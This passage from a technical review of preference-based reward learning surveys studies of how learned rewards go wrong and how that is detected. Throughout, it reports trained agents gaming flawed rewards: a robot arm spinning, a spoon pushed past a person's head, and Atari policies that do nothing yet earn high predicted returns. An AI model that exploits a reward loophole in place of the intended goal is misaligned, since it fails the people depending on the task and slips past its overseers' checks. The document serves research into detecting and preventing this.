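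In simulation, Torne and colleagues also gave the single-preference method as many judgements as their own. The single-preference method succeeded 79 per cent of the time at putting objects into containers and theirs succeeded 84 per cent of the time, a difference within the margin of error. On the peg task their method was clearly ahead, with a throughput of 1.19 against 0.73. Separate criteria therefore seem most useful when the recordings are good in different ways. Three of the researchers helped collect the preferences for the real robot, so it is unclear how well the format would work for people new to the system.

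Separate answers also don't show how the criteria trade off. The coffee robot's owner could say that one trip was faster and the other kept off the rug without revealing how long a detour they would accept to avoid the rug. With this method, the owner decides that later by choosing the target scores. An overall comparison between a short trip across the rug and a longer one around it tests this tradeoff directly.

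## How does a reward learned from comparisons go wrong, and how can that be detected?

T-REX's reward for Pong and the frozen Atari rewards are examples of learned rewards that went wrong. A reward model can lead to useless behaviour even when it predicts a judge's answers almost perfectly.

### Features that merely accompany success

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied how reward models come to rely on spurious features, which correlate with success in the recordings but are not part of the goal. In the three main tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

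For each task, the researchers recorded a policy trained on the true reward, with between 0 and 100 per cent of its actions replaced by random ones. A program then compared every pair of recordings by true return, so 40, 120 or 324 recordings gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. The researchers tested each reward model learned from these comparisons on the 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and measured how often that policy succeeded.

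The table gives the results for the largest set of comparisons. The last two columns show each policy's return under the learned reward.

| Task | Held-out pairs correct | Success, policy from learned reward | Success, policy from true reward | Learned return of first policy | Learned return of second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
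| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In all three tasks, the worse policy earned the higher return under the learned reward. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the learned reward as intended, and the error was in the reward itself.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the recordings, joint speed correlated slightly with high reward, so the model learned a small positive weight on speed. No recording contained very fast spinning, but at a high enough speed even a small weight can produce a large return.

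The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. If the spoon's position is +10 in front of the face, 0 at the mouth and −10 behind the head, the true reward falls with distance from 0. A reward that rises as the position value decreases also ranks every approach from the front correctly, but it keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth. Nearly all the recordings showed approaches from the front, so they provided little evidence to distinguish the two rewards.

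Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6 to 60 per cent in feeding, but only from 4 to 10 per cent in reaching and from 0 to 1 per cent in scratching. A person giving 750 answers an hour would need about 70 hours to make that many comparisons.

HalfCheetah was an exception. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned reward was about as high for the good policy as for the policy trained on it, or higher, so Tien and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to reinforcement learning. They explain that HalfCheetah's true reward depends on essentially one feature, forward speed, which the model received directly. This agrees with Cui and colleagues' remark that extrapolation is easy in running tasks.

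### Irrelevant inputs, noisy answers and missing information

The reaching model's inputs included joint angles and speeds, which have no effect on the true reward. The robot performed much better when the researchers removed all such inputs, and worse with each one they left in. Removing irrelevant inputs did not fix the feeding task, because the input that model had used incorrectly was the spoon's position, which it needs.

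They also varied how the simulated comparer answered. One version followed the Bradley–Terry model, one gave less weight to the early part of a recording, one flipped 10 per cent of its answers, and one skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor. All this noise made the learned policies worse. The Bradley–Terry comparer got fewer than 3 per cent of its answers wrong, far fewer than most human judges do, yet the policies learned from its answers were much worse than those learned from error-free answers.

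Accuracy on held-out pairs did not reveal the problem. It was at least as high with the Bradley–Terry comparer and the comparer that skipped pairs as with error-free answers. Some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than models that had 98.5 per cent accuracy and were trained on less data.

Hiding relevant information from the reward model did even more damage. In another feeding test, the comparer's answers depended on where the food went, but the reward model could not observe the food. The resulting robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded 4 per cent of the time. A reward model that could observe the food led to 97 per cent success, well above the 60 per cent in the main test, so the two set-ups evidently differed. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99 per cent without observing the food, so the information was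 essential only for learning the goal.

Complete information may not be enough for a reward model to learn a goal that combines many inputs. Scratching, for example, requires the robot's tool to touch the right area, move between contacts and press gently. The reward model had all the measurements it needed but did not learn this combination. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had just scratched correctly.

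### When people judge the decisions

A reward can also come out wrong because the program misreads what the answers mean. Instead of the standard assumption that people judge a clip by its total reward, Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge it by regret, which is the return that the clip's decisions gave up. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)],

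where V is the highest return still achievable from a state. The chance of preferring one clip is then the logistic function of the other clip's regret minus its own.

Suppose the coffee robot is six squares from the desk, with no rug nearby, and each move of one square earns a reward of −1. In one clip it moves two squares closer, and in another it moves two squares further away. Both clips collect −2, so the standard model predicts that the owner will prefer each clip 50 per cent of the time. The first clip's regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and the second's is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The regret model predicts that the owner will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time, which seems much closer to what people would do.

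When outcomes depend on luck, the regret model scores each action by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins. The model therefore assumes that people prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can prefer either, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

Regret also has a theoretical advantage. A clip has zero regret if every move in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. With unlimited answers about every pair of clips, the top-ranked clips are therefore enough to identify the optimal moves in every state, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Error-free answers based on summed reward are not always enough to identify those moves.

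Knox and colleagues tested the model on people by having Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare clips from a delivery game. The vehicle gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, coins added a point and roadblocks subtracted one. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did, and rewards fitted using regret tended to produce policies better aligned with the true reward. This was a favourable test, though, because people can work out which moves are good in a small game with explicit rules.

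The model assumes that judges recognise optimal behaviour, and Knox and colleagues accept that this is less true of people with less expertise. This is a serious drawback for learning from imperfect demonstrators, because it brings back much of the assumption that ranking was meant to avoid. Fitting is also harder, because V depends on the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward, so the researchers used an approximation.

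*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens if people judge by regret but a program fits their answers as if they judged by total reward. The number fitted to each move then approximates the move's advantage, which is the negative of its regret. A policy that maximises these numbers still picks the best moves, provided the fit has not added a constant to all of them. But, like the owner's recorded moves, the numbers go out of date if somebody moves the rug.

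### Judges with mistaken beliefs

The main objection to the regret model is that the judge may have false beliefs. Suppose a door near the kitchen is locked, but the owner thinks the robot can go through it straight to the desk, and so prefers clips in which the robot heads for the door. A program that represents the door as locked, and assumes the owner knows this, will infer that the owner wants the robot at the door.

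Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use a similar example to argue for a different score, the bootstrapped return:

score = reward in the clip + V(end).

Here V is the judge's estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The program fits the reward and V together and keeps only the reward. The owner's mistake about the door goes into V, so it does not distort the reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method recovers a reward matching the judge's preferences if, among other conditions, the judge compares clips by imagining how each would continue.

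They tested it with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid of 25 squares. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even for a grid this small, that would take 20 hours of human answers. Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because the two V terms then cancel.

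If people judge by summed reward, the bootstrapped model also works, because V can be zero everywhere, but the regret model can fail. For example, a good room where staying carries a slightly larger penalty than leaving might be next to a bad room where every step carries a large penalty. A judge who counts only the reward within one-step clips will prefer leaving, and a program that assumes the judge used regret will infer that leaving is the right decision. If people judge by regret but hold mistaken beliefs, none of the three models reliably recovers the goal.

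*SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise between summed reward and regret. It assumes only that judges understand how the policy they are watching is likely to continue, which they may learn from the clips.

No human experiment has settled which model is best, but choosing questions carefully can avoid part of the dispute. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that summed reward and regret give identical predictions when each action has only one possible outcome and both recordings start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The coffee robot's owner meets these conditions by comparing complete trips from the kitchen to the desk, but not by comparing clips of a second or two from the middle of a trip.

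### Sampling many rewards that fit

A single fitted reward gives no sign of how many others would have fitted as well. Bayesian REX, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, introduced, samples a large number of them. It works in four steps:

1. Train a neural network to summarise each game screen as 64 features. The network learns from the ranking and from tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting which action came between two screens.
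2. Freeze the network, so that the reward is a weighted sum of the 64 features.
3. Start with random weights and propose a small random change. Accept it if it makes the ranking more probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old. Over many repetitions, weights that explain the ranking better come up more often.
4. To evaluate a policy, run it, add up its features, and calculate its return under every sampled set of weights. The value that 95 per cent of these returns exceed serves as a cautious lower bound.

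With 66 comparisons, drawing 100,000 sets of weights took about five minutes on a laptop. For an Atari game, standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from the demonstrated actions, would need more than ten hours of reinforcement learning for each sample.

Brown and colleagues could compare the two methods only in small grid worlds. They created 100 worlds of 36 squares with four known features, and used random walks of 20 steps as the suboptimal demonstrations. The table gives the average loss, which is how far the resulting policy's return fell short of the best possible.

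| Method and data | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX, ranked random walks | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Standard method, the same random walks | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Standard method, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

With 20 random walks, the loss was 0.006 for Bayesian REX and 3.078 for the standard method. This contrast exaggerates Bayesian REX's advantage, because the standard method ignored the ranking and treated random movement as nearly optimal. A version that treated some of the walks as good examples and others as bad ones had a loss of 0.843, still far worse than Bayesian REX. The third row shows that 20 ranked random walks were about as informative as 20 perfect demonstrations, but the ranking contained no errors and the program knew the right features in advance.

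### Did the bounds expose reward hacking?

For Atari, Brown and colleagues used the same 12 ranked demonstrations per game as T-REX. Policies trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games tested. The researchers then checked whether the bounds could be used to detect a policy that does nothing, which in some games can earn a high learned return just by surviving.

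The table compares doing nothing with the best of four partly trained policies and, for Breakout, with a policy trained by Bayesian REX. Predicted returns are on an arbitrary scale.

| Game and policy | True score | Average predicted return | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
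| Breakout, trained by Bayesian REX | 401 | 98.2 | −370 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest, partly trained | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 0 | 2,472 | 843 |

In all three games, doing nothing had a higher average predicted return than the partly trained policy. This problem was clear from the bound in Beam Rider, less clear in Breakout, and not visible at all in Seaquest. In Breakout, by far the best policy also had the worst bound, because it hit layers of bricks that no demonstration had reached and the ranking therefore did not show whether hitting them was good.

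Adding one or two ranked recordings corrected the learned reward in both games. In Breakout, the researchers added a recording of the good policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one of doing nothing, ranked below them. This changed the two policies' bounds to 289 and −13.5 respectively. In Seaquest, adding a single recording of doing nothing lowered that policy's bound to −578. Ranking these recordings takes minutes, but someone first has to think of testing a policy that does nothing. The researchers only re-evaluated existing policies, so a new policy trained on the corrected reward might have exploited a different loophole.

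Other tests showed the same bias toward long episodes. In Space Invaders, a person who hid behind a barrier and never fired scored 0 but got a bound of 39.0, while a person who shot only some of the aliens scored 315 and got 25.9. Comparing only the first 600 steps of each recording gave the correct order, with bounds of 13.8 for the person who hid and 15.0 for the person who shot.

### What each check can miss

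The usual first check is to hold back some comparisons and see whether the reward model predicts them. This check misses a spurious feature that also accompanies success in the held-back recordings, as it did with the spinning arm. It is much more useful if the test pairs separate the feature from success. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested reward models in situations that differed from training. They found a correlation of 0.92 between the models' accuracy in those situations and the success of the resulting policies on a set of robot-arm tasks. However, somebody has to suspect which association is misleading before they can build such a test.

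If the true score is known, as it is in a simulator, researchers can compare it with the learned reward directly. The result depends on which states they use, so a close match on recorded behaviour can favour the wrong model. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards in the feeding task. On the training recordings, the reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the truth than the one learned from error-free answers (0.136 against 0.165). On states visited during reinforcement learning, the reward learned from error-free answers was closer (0.130 against 0.164).

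Saliency maps show how much the predicted reward would change if each input changed slightly. In the feeding task, the map showed that the reward kept increasing in the same direction even behind the person's head, where it should have reversed. In the reaching task, the weight on joint speed was small and looked dangerous only beside a second map, which showed how widely joint speed varied once the robot had learned to spin. These maps help people who already know what the reward should depend on, and they are easier to read for a dozen named measurements than for camera images.

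A more direct check is to ask people to compare the trained policy with the demonstrations. Anyone who saw the spinning arm would prefer successful reaching, even though the learned reward scored the spinning far higher. People can still miss harm that the video does not show, such as too much force on a patient's arm.

More comparisons may not fix an error in the reward, even after it has been found. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues repeatedly recorded ten attempts by the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original recordings, and updated the reward and the policy. The behaviour was still poor after 50 rounds. Even with only 40 original recordings, each round would take at least 445 comparisons, or more than 22,000 over the 50 rounds. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, continued comparisons generally prevented lasting reward hacking.

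Posterior bounds, such as those from Bayesian REX, need no extra answers at first and can show which policies are worth watching. They cannot reveal a feature that the network failed to learn, and they depend on accurate rankings and on sampling for long enough. Simpler substitutes have different weaknesses. Brown and colleagues tried an ensemble of five T-REX networks, which rated doing nothing below all four partly trained policies in all five games. But it also raised false alarms. In Beam Rider, for example, it gave the best of those policies a lower bound than the worst. Another substitute, which randomly switches off parts of one network, failed to flag doing nothing in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest.

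### Remedies and what they cost people

The remedy that takes the least effort is to choose better inputs, by removing irrelevant measurements or adding a meaningful one such as "scratched". This requires no more comparisons, but it requires someone who understands the task. Tien and colleagues tried an automatic alternative, a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour, but the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well, and performance got worse.

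Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied the harder case in which no new recordings can be collected. They built six small grid tasks with deliberate spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Successful recordings end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward model can learn to reward calm water, which the agent can then achieve without going anywhere.

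IMPEC keeps a sorted list of recordings. It picks the recording whose place in the list would reveal the most about the reward, and collects comparisons until it finds that place. It then adds all the comparisons that follow from the new position. On the simpler tasks, IMPEC used 150 random pairs and 150 sorting questions, while the standard method used 300 random pairs.

IMPEC had a higher average return than the standard method in all six tasks, though every method did badly in one of them. In a separate test, it failed in 2 of 25 runs, compared with 6 of 25 for the standard method (p = 0.08). The evidence is suggestive but not strong. In one test, the standard method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC. Chen and colleagues call this ten times as much data because IMPEC began with 150 pairs, but it is five times as many answers as IMPEC used. The simulated answers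 contained little noise, and the researchers acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to noise. One wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place and so create many wrong comparisons.

Hwang and colleagues instead ask for a short reason with each answer, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a vector, or list of numbers, and represents each recording as a vector with the same number of entries. It splits each recording's vector into a part parallel to the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it. Training makes the first part explain the preference. In the stricter version, training also pushes the second part to contribute equally to both recordings' rewards.

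In their main test, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, so colour predicted every training answer within each task. The researchers then swapped the colours and tested the reward models again. The table gives the accuracy after the swap for models trained on both tasks.

| Method | Comparisons per task | Picking | Placing |
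|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 200 | 57% | 67% |
| No reasons | 1,000 | 60% | 82% |
| No reasons | 2,000 | 69% | 77% |
| With reasons (stricter ReCouPLe) | 200 | 73% | 75% |
| With reasons (stricter ReCouPLe) | 1,000 | 82% | 94% |
| With reasons (stricter ReCouPLe) | 2,000 | 91% | 92% |

Two hundred comparisons with reasons were about as useful as 2,000 without. If a comparison takes 5 seconds and a reason another 20, the 200 with reasons take about 83 minutes per task and the 2,000 without take about 167. People may not need to give a reason for every answer. With 1,000 comparisons and reasons for only a quarter of them, accuracy was 78 per cent for picking and 94 per cent for placing.

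A program wrote all the answers and reasons in these tests, and in the cube tasks the reasons were always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be noisy or costly to collect. People may also give whichever reason is easiest to put into words. If the coffee robot's owner preferred a trip because it avoided the rug, but says it was better "because it was faster", ReCouPLe would train the reward to explain the choice by speed.
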